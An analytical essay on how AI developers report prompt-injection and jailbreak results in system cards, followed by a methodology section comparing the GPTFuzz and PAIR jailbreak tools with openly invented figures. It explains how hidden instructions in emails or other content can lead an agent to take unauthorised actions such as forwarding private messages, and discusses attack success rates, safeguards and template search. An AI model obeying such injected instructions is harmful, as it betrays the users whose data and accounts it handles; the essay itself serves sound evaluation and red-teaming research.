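After a company withdraws a version of a commercial model, the safety report it published with that version may be the only record of how well the version resisted attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic, which call these reports system cards, have both published attack results for their newest models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers OpenAI's flagship model, and Anthropic (2026) summarises the system cards of its Claude models on a page called the Transparency Hub. Many of these results concern prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

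### An unauthorised action instead of a harmful answer

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads while working for someone else, such as an email containing an instruction to forward the user's private messages. The attack succeeds if the model takes the unauthorised action, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer, usually to the attacker. An action is often easier to judge than an answer, because evaluators can check a log to see whether the model sent the messages. The harm from a prompt injection depends on what the model has permission to do, so the same weakness matters more in an assistant that can send email than in one that can only read it.

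A model can be good at refusing harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, slightly more than the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 (81.0%). But on a prompt-injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 7.1% of cases and against Opus 5.5 in 1.0%.

OpenAI also calls a user's attempts to override the developer's instructions "direct" prompt injection, though these are closer to jailbreaks. Hidden instructions in outside content are "indirect" injections. A reported failure rate can depend on which type was tested. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, of about 0.05% on direct attacks and 3.77% on indirect ones.

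### What the reports state

Several of the injection results come from Gray Swan, a security firm. It built one benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, and makes an adaptive attacker called Shade. It also ran a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper co-written by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's own attacker is a model called GPT-Red. OpenAI also reports a refusal rate for cybersecurity jailbreaks in a separate post on preparing Astra for release.

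In the table, "safeguards" are protections added around the model, such as classifiers. OpenAI reports the GPT-Red results as the share of attacks defended against, and these figures are converted here to the share that succeeded. "Not stated" means not stated in Anthropic's summaries; the full system cards give more detail.

| Test | Goals | Attacker | Attempts | Access | Safeguards | Judge | Unit counted | Result |
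|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed jailbreaks | Biology, violence and cybersecurity; number not stated | Fixed prompts written by attacker models | Not stated | Sends prompts | Off | Not stated | Attacks refused | Astra refuses more than Sol |
| OpenAI, cyber jailbreaks | Disallowed cyber help; number not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Requests refused | Astra 91.5%, Sol 59% |
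| OpenAI, multi-turn jailbreaks | Not stated | Adaptive models | Several budgets | Sends prompts, reads answers | Off | Scores harmful help; not named | Success only if the model resists all n attempts | Astra better than earlier models |
| OpenAI, indirect injection | Not stated | GPT-Red | Not stated | Text in outside content | Not stated | Not stated | Queries | Astra 0.21%, Sol 3.77% |
| OpenAI, Gray Swan | Harmful actions in coding, tool use and computer use | 1,810 curated attacks | 15 per scenario | Text in outside content | On for Astra; not stated for Sol | Not stated | At least one success in 15 | Astra 8.5%, Sol 27.0% |
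| Anthropic, Gray Swan | Coding, tool use and computer use; number not stated | Benchmark attacks; origin not stated | 15 | Text in outside content | Off | Not stated | At least one success in 15 | Opus 5.5 1.0%, Haiku 5.5 7.1% |
| Anthropic, Shade, computer use | 14 scenarios | Adaptive model | 200 per scenario | Not stated | Off, then on | Not stated | Attempts | Fable 5.1 0.07% both times |
| Anthropic, Gray Swan's trained attacker | 54 coding and computer scenarios | Model trained against earlier Claude models | 200 per scenario | Text in outside content | Off | Not stated | Attempts | Haiku 5.5 under 0.1% |

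The table's refusal rates for harmful cybersecurity requests, 91.5% for Astra and 81.0% for Opus 5.5, are not directly comparable. OpenAI used jailbreaks, while Anthropic made 61 plain requests to a coding agent, ten times each. The two companies may also have classified different kinds of security work as forbidden when they built their test sets.

### One model, three attack rates

GPT-5.6 Sol has at least three published attack success rates for indirect prompt injection. The table lists two of them, 3.77% with GPT-Red and 27.0% with Gray Swan's attacks. The third, 20.0% within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

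The GPT-Red figure of 3.77% is an average per query, while the other two figures allow 15 attempts, which probably explains some of the gap. For Opus 5, the rate was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15, a tenfold difference.

Even OpenAI's own models rank differently across the tests. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less often against the smaller models Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%) than against Sol. On the Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 card, Sol was the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models. Perhaps GPT-Red is better at finding Sol's weaknesses, or the number of attempts affects the models differently.

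The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a lower attack success rate for Opus 5, 0% across 129 browser scenarios. This is compatible with the 2.0%, since the tests cover different tasks. The 0% result doesn't establish that Opus 5 is immune in a browser, because if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level.

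### Astra and Opus 5.5

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5.5's 1.0% look the most comparable. Both come from Gray Swan tests of indirect injection and measure how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. A reader could easily conclude that Astra is eight or nine times as vulnerable as Opus 5.5.

Sol's results are a reason to doubt that conclusion. Sol scored 20.0% in one developer's report and 27.0% in the other's, so the two tests must have differed in some way. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from competitions held in early 2026, up to April. Anthropic's summary doesn't include the number of attacks in its version or when Gray Swan collected them. The version of Sol could also have differed, since OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions.

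The overall rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Haiku 5.5's 7.1% combines 0.2% in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% in computer use, where the model operates a screen. Weighting the three kinds of task equally would raise the average to 9.5% without any change in the model.

The tests also differed in their safeguards. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without its extra protections, while OpenAI describes the Astra version it tested as "safeguards-enabled" without saying which ones. Safeguards can greatly affect the results. In one browser test of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded with safeguards off and 0.5% with them on, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

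Even so, the evidence in the documents somewhat favors Opus 5.5. Any safeguards should have helped Astra. In OpenAI's test, Astra's rate was 31% of Sol's. Applying that ratio to the 20.0% that Sol scored in the Opus 5 card gives about 6%, well above Opus 5.5's 1.0%. This assumes that whatever lowered Sol's rate would have lowered Astra's in proportion, and that the benchmark didn't change between the reports on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. I think this is a reasonable guess about this type of attack, but not a ranking.

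A different pair of figures would reverse the order. Astra's 0.21% with GPT-Red is lower than Opus 5.5's 1.0%, but the 0.21% counts single queries in a test that OpenAI designed, and OpenAI had trained Astra against the same kind of attack.

We can rank the two models only if we know that they faced the same attacks in the same agent software, with the same safeguards and comparable reasoning settings. Results for each scenario would then show whether the gap was larger than expected by chance. The simplest way to get all this is for one tester to run both models. Anthropic's charts include other developers' models, but Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were not tested on the computer-use tasks, where Haiku 5.5 did worst. Their averages leave out those tasks, so they would look too good next to Haiku 5.5's 7.1%.

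### Comparisons within one report

Results for two models from the same developer are easier to compare. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 83.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. Anthropic tested both without extra safeguards, and the 76-point drop is far too large to be due to chance. Judge errors could explain it only if they differed greatly between the two models.

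It is less clear what the drop means for future attackers. Haiku 5.5 came out in October 2026. If Anthropic's version of the benchmark dates from early 2026, as OpenAI's does, its attacks could have been written to target the older model but not Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's other test has a similar bias, because Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier Claude models. That attacker succeeded in 58% of coding attempts on Haiku 4.5 and fewer than one in 1,000 on Haiku 5.5.

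OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its fixed jailbreak test, calling the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and Sol "expected" because attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models. The effect can be large. If two equally robust models each fall for a random 10% of prompts, and a tester keeps only the prompts that worked on the first model, the first will fail on all of them and the second on about 10%. OpenAI doesn't say that it filtered the prompts this strictly. Its multi-turn test is better evidence that Astra has improved in general, because it used adaptive attackers quite different from those in Astra's training.

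The Shade results on computer use also allow a comparison between models from one company, though the size of the improvement depends heavily on whether success is counted per attempt or per scenario. Against Claude Fable 5.1, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), but they were in different scenarios, so Shade succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios (14%). For the older Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports success rates without safeguards of 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, so this was probably the same test, or one built the same way. If so, compared with Opus 4.6 without safeguards, an attacker's chance of success fell about 250-fold for a single attempt but only by a factor of five or six over 200 attempts at a scenario.

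Smaller differences in the same test mean little. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded five times in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic says can't be distinguished from Fable 5.1's two. A quick calculation supports this. If the models were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, seven successes would split at least that unevenly about 45% of the time. The results also don't show whether safeguards help, since there were only two successes with them off and the rate was unchanged with them on.

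### How much should developers disclose?

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Anyone can use a published attack as long as it works. Test prompts lose value once developers can train on them. OpenAI kept one attacker out of Astra's training for this reason, and half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test come from that attacker. Details of a filter or a judge might help someone evade it.

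These reasons don't apply to most of the gaps in the table. An attacker learns almost nothing from the number of scenarios, the number of attempts, the counting rule or the judge's error rates, but a reader needs them to interpret the result. For example, a judge that wrongly accepted 0.1% of failed attempts would produce, on average, about three false successes in 2,800 attempts, more than the two successes that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1.

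It is harder to decide whether developers should publish breakdowns by type of task. Attackers can learn from Anthropic's figure of 24.4% for computer use where Haiku 5.5 is weakest. But customers can use the same figure to decide where to limit the model's permissions, and an attacker could probably find the weakness in a few tries anyway, so I think Anthropic was right to publish it.

Detailed figures can also embarrass developers, which gives them a less respectable reason not to publish. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 became a headline because Anthropic had published a result measured without safeguards. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 reported a prompt injection test in one setting, using attacks the company already knew. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models nearly always pass it, and the Astra card has the broader results in the table. OpenAI's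 shorter public summary, *Safety overview* (2026), calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" but gives no attack rates.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini, and it refers readers to the company's safety reports for full evaluation results. But VentureBeat found that the Gemini 3 card gave relative improvements instead of absolute attack rates. If a developer reports only that attacks succeed half as often as before, the rate could have fallen from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

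A developer could fill many of these gaps without publishing any prompts. It could number the scenarios, label each with its type of task, and list how many attempts it allowed and which succeeded. Readers could then calculate the success rate per attempt and per scenario for any smaller number of attempts, and check whether one or two easy scenarios accounted for most of the successes.

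## How would one compare two tools fairly?

A team can control for most of the differences between published results by running both tools itself. GPTFuzz and PAIR make a good test case because GPTFuzz searches for templates that work on many goals, while PAIR writes new prompts for each one. He et al. ran both on JailbreakBench with the same limits on target calls and averaged the results over five target models. GPTFuzz led 5.6% to 0.8% with one call per goal, but PAIR led 29.8% to 17.4% with five calls and 54.4% to 39.8% with 100. The ranking also depended on the target: with HarmBench goals and 100 calls, PAIR was far ahead on GPT-4o, but GPTFuzz led on Llama 3.1 70B (82.5% to 74.5%).

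These tests changed how both tools work. Judging by the listed settings, GPTFuzz restarted for each goal, so it couldn't reuse templates from earlier goals, and PAIR ran as one conversation of up to 100 rounds instead of many short ones. The comparison below uses invented results and runs each tool more as its developers intended.

### Deciding what to compare

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend starting with a threat model and a precise definition of what is to be measured. For example, suppose an attacker has a list of harmful requests and wants a usable answer to each. They can send prompts to a hosted model and read its replies, but can't see its weights or change its settings. They know GPTFuzz's public seeds and can make at most 60 calls for each request once they start on it.

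The team must also define what counts as a usable answer for each kind of harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and actionable to cause harm, whereas harassing text can be harmful in itself.

Each tool submits one response per goal, chosen by its own search scorer, and the goal counts as broken if that response is a real success. An any-of-K rate, which counts a goal as broken if any of K responses is judged a success, would be unfair here. GPTFuzz will make five calls per test goal and PAIR will make 60, so the final judge would have 12 times as many chances to credit PAIR with a false success. With one submission per goal, the judge has only one such chance for either tool. This rule also suits an attacker who can't tell which of several answers is correct.

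### Separating search goals from test goals

The team collects 200 goals, removes near-duplicates and checks that answering each one would really be harmful. It then splits them at random into 100 search goals and 100 test goals.

GPTFuzz uses 50,000 target calls on the search goals, and the team keeps the five templates that succeed on the most goals. GPTFuzz then tries only those five on each test goal. PAIR searches directly on the test goals, with 20 conversations of three rounds each. This is fair because a real attacker also knows the request they want answered. But the team can't adjust PAIR's settings after seeing the test results, and any calls it uses to tune them on the search goals count toward PAIR's total. In this example, PAIR uses its published instructions and needs no tuning.

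Maple and colleagues would also want results for several settings of each tool, including the share of goals that at least one setting breaks. Combining settings allows more attempts at each goal, so the combined rate needs its own baseline of unchanged requests. Maple and colleagues don't ask for this baseline, but Nguyen and colleagues do, because they want every attack compared with the same number of unchanged requests.

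### Freezing the target and logging every call

For an open model, the team saves the weights, system prompt, chat template and sampling settings. For a commercial model, it can request a dated version, as He and colleagues did for GPT-4o and GPT-5. For Claude and Gemini, they had to use the version the provider was serving at the time. The team can reduce the effect of an unannounced update by alternating between the tools and sending the same few control prompts every day. The test runs are easy to alternate, but GPTFuzz has to finish its search before its templates can be tested, so an update after the search could make them look worse.

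Both tools use the same language model to write prompts. In He and colleagues' tests, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B in that role raised PAIR's average on JailbreakBench from 54.4% to 62.6% and lowered GPTFuzz's from 39.8% to 32.0%. PAIR's lead roughly doubled, so the team should repeat the comparison with a second prompt-writing model.

He et al. count every response from the target as a call, including refusals, blocked requests and warm-up attempts, and count each response in a batch separately. Nguyen et al. would keep every prompt and response in order, the scores that guided the search, failed calls and retries, and separate counts of calls to other models.

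Such a log can reveal mistakes that don't show up in a results table. In one of He and colleagues' tests, GPTFuzz broke 3% of goals with an average of 61.4 target calls. They count each failed goal as 100 calls, so the average should have been at least 97. Some searches may have ended before using their full budget, which would have put GPTFuzz at a disadvantage, or the average may be wrong. The order of the calls would show which explanation is right.

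If PAIR stops when its search scorer accepts a response, nobody can tell from the log what it would have achieved with a stricter scorer. The team therefore lets every run continue to its limit and records the call at which the tool would have stopped.

### Baselines and results

The team sends each test goal unchanged as many times as the attack calls the target, using the same settings and the same scorer to pick a response. It also tests the five human-written seeds that did best on the search goals, which shows whether GPTFuzz's mutations added anything. The invented results are:

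| Method | Target calls before the test | Target calls per test goal | Test goals broken (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| Five best human-written seeds | 7,700 | 5 | 47 |
| GPTFuzz | 50,000 | 5 | 65 |
| Unchanged request | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| PAIR | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Unchanged request | 0 | 505 | 55 |
| PAIR with 168 conversations | 0 | 504 | 70 |

With 60 calls, PAIR broke only ten more goals than plain repetition. GPTFuzz broke 47 more than repetition with five calls, but 29 of those came from choosing good seeds and 18 from mutating them.

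### Who pays for the search?

For an attacker with only these 100 goals, GPTFuzz used 50,500 calls, or 505 per goal. With about the same number of calls, PAIR broke 70 goals, five more than GPTFuzz. There is little sign that GPTFuzz is better for this attacker.

With more goals, the attacker can spread GPTFuzz's search cost over all of them. If the search costs S calls, GPTFuzz then uses a calls per goal and PAIR uses b, the totals are equal at

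n = S / (b − a)

The break-even point here is 50,000 / (60 − 5), or about 909 goals, where each tool has used roughly 54,500 calls in total. Beyond that point the ranking of the two tools reverses, because GPTFuzz uses fewer calls than PAIR and, if its templates keep working as well as they did in the test, breaks 65% of the goals to PAIR's 50%.

Early stopping raises the break-even point because it saves more calls per goal for PAIR than for GPTFuzz. If PAIR averages 36 calls per goal when it stops at the first response its scorer accepts, and GPTFuzz averages three, the totals are equal at about 1,515 goals. Without early stopping in the test, ending GPTFuzz's search after 20,000 calls would lower the break-even point to about 364 goals, but it might produce worse templates.

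An attacker who copies the five templates from a website doesn't have to run the search, so GPTFuzz takes less work than the other tool from the first goal onward. But if the provider updates the model and the templates stop working, the attacker has to run another search. The work of the first search is then spread over only the goals attacked before the update.

The break-even point also depends on which calls the team counts. With 100 search goals, 50,000 target calls are enough to test 500 templates. If each template took one call to the model that writes prompts, GPTFuzz needed 500 of those calls in total. PAIR needs 60 per goal, so it passes 500 at the ninth goal. An attacker who cares mainly about calls to the prompt-writing model would prefer GPTFuzz after far fewer goals.

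### Checking the judge

GPTFuzz's classifier and PAIR's scorer both influence which responses the tools submit, so neither can be the final judge. Nguyen and colleagues recommend an independent judge where possible, but in their own study Qwen3-30B both guided PAIR's search and applied the StrongREJECT instructions to the final responses. The team here uses a third model from another company as the final judge.

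A new judge can still make mistakes that favour one tool, so people label a random sample of accepted and rejected responses from each. The team removes the tool's name and shuffles the responses, so that the labellers don't know which tool produced them. Suppose the final judge accepted 65 GPTFuzz responses and 50 PAIR responses, and people found:

| | GPTFuzz | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes among 40 accepted responses | 38 (95%) | 32 (80%) |
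| Real successes among 20 rejected responses | 1 (5%) | 2 (10%) |
| Estimated real successes among all 100 | 65 × 0.95 + 35 × 0.05 ≈ 64 | 50 × 0.80 + 50 × 0.10 = 45 |

The samples are too small to establish that GPTFuzz's lead is really larger than 15 points, but they make it unlikely that the judge's errors account for the whole lead. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each attack method and target, and correcting the success rates statistically when the error rates differ significantly. Nguyen and colleagues focus more on checking the judge itself. They would also test whether harmless changes such as formatting alter the verdict, and label responses on which judges disagree. Those responses help find errors, but they aren't a random sample, so they shouldn't be included in the estimate above.

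### How sure can the team be?

A success rate from a small test is uncertain even if the judge is perfect. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the rewriting attack's 64% on Vicuna meant 32 goals out of 50. A standard way to express the uncertainty is Wilson's confidence interval. With p for the measured rate, n for the number of goals and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

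For 32 out of 50, the interval runs from about 50% to 76%. This assumes the goals are a random sample of the requests the claim covers, which is rarely true of a public test set.

In the invented comparison, the intervals are about 55% to 74% for GPTFuzz and 40% to 60% for PAIR. They overlap, but that doesn't mean the difference is due to chance, because both tools faced the same 100 goals. What matters is how often one tool succeeded where the other failed. The same totals could come from very different results:

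| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools broke the goal | 45 | 25 |
| Only GPTFuzz did | 20 | 40 |
| Only PAIR did | 5 | 25 |
| Neither did | 30 | 10 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | about 0.004 | about 0.08 |

McNemar's test ignores the goals on which the tools agree. If the tools were equally effective, each remaining goal would be as likely to be broken by GPTFuzz alone as by PAIR alone. In case A, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would then happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. In case B, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would happen about 8% of the time, which is much weaker evidence of a difference. Published totals of 65% and 50% fit both cases, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the outcome for each goal. These outcomes also show how many goals an attacker with both tools would break, which is 70 in case A and 90 in case B.

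Even a p-value of 0.004 supports only a claim about these five templates. Another GPTFuzz search might have found better or worse ones, and a lucky search raises the result on every test goal at once. PAIR runs a separate search for each goal, so its good and bad luck largely averages out. Suppose the team repeats everything five times with new random choices:

| Complete run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
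|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 65 | 52 | 61 | 48 | 59 | 57 |
| PAIR | 50 | 53 | 47 | 51 | 49 | 50 |

The first GPTFuzz search happened to produce the best result of the five. Across all the runs, GPTFuzz leads by an average of 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 15, so the team can't be confident that GPTFuzz is generally better even on these goals. The average result also weakens the case for using GPTFuzz with a large number of goals, though it doesn't change the break-even point in calls.

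Nguyen et al. recommend repeated runs and warn that many responses within one run are no substitute. They didn't repeat their own experiments, so they make no claims of statistical significance. He et al. estimate uncertainty by randomly resampling the original goals 2,000 times and recalculating the success rates. This shows how much the choice of goals matters, but not how much a new search would differ, because it reuses the same responses. Chouldechova et al. don't include repeated runs among their four main recommendations, which mostly concern validity rather than chance.

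Five GPTFuzz searches would require 250,000 calls to the target model. A team that can't make that many can still publish the result of one search, as long as it limits its claim to the templates that search produced.

### Reading published results

Most readers can't run these tools themselves and have to rely on published results. In 2023, Yu and colleagues reported that GPTFuzz's five best templates succeeded on 87 of 100 goals against Llama-2-7B. Mehrotra and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded on none of 50 goals against the same model, with 60 calls per goal. These results don't establish that GPTFuzz is far better, because the studies used different goals and judges, and Yu and colleagues tested GPTFuzz on the same goals it had used to search for templates. Rescoring both sets of responses with the same judge would remove only one of these differences, but Llama-2 is still available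 to download, so a new comparison is possible.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct such problems afterwards unless the original experiment kept very detailed records. They had to run their own experiments because logged data wasn't enough. The table sorts common differences between papers by what a comparison would require.

| Difference between the papers | What a comparison requires | Remaining problem |
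|---|---|---|
| Different judges or cut-offs | Saved responses: apply one judge to all of them | Early stopping may have prevented later successes |
| One-shot rate against any-of-K rate | Saved responses: recalculate both with one rule | Works only if the paper kept every attempt, not just the best |
| Different limits on target calls | Saved responses in order: cut the longer run short | A tool might have searched differently had it known the lower limit |
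| Best setting against all settings combined | Saved results for each goal and setting | Maple and colleagues note that published rates alone aren't enough |
| Partly different goals | Saved results for each goal: compare the shared ones | The shared goals may be few or unusually easy |
| Templates chosen on the goals that score them | New runs on new goals | Splitting the old goals removes luck in the final choice, but not the search's adaptation to them |
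| No resampling baseline | New runs with the unchanged goals | The target must still be available |
| Different attacker models, system prompts, filters or temperatures | New runs with matched settings | The ranking may hold only for the settings chosen |
| Only one complete search per tool | New complete searches | Expensive for tools with a large search cost |
| Different versions of a commercial model, since withdrawn | Nothing can repair it | A new judge can correct each rate, but not remove the difference between versions |
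| Counting rule not stated, and no saved results | Nothing can repair it | The percentage could mean several different things |
| Different threat models, such as an attacker with the weights and one without | The rates answer different questions | New runs help only if both tools can work under one threat model |
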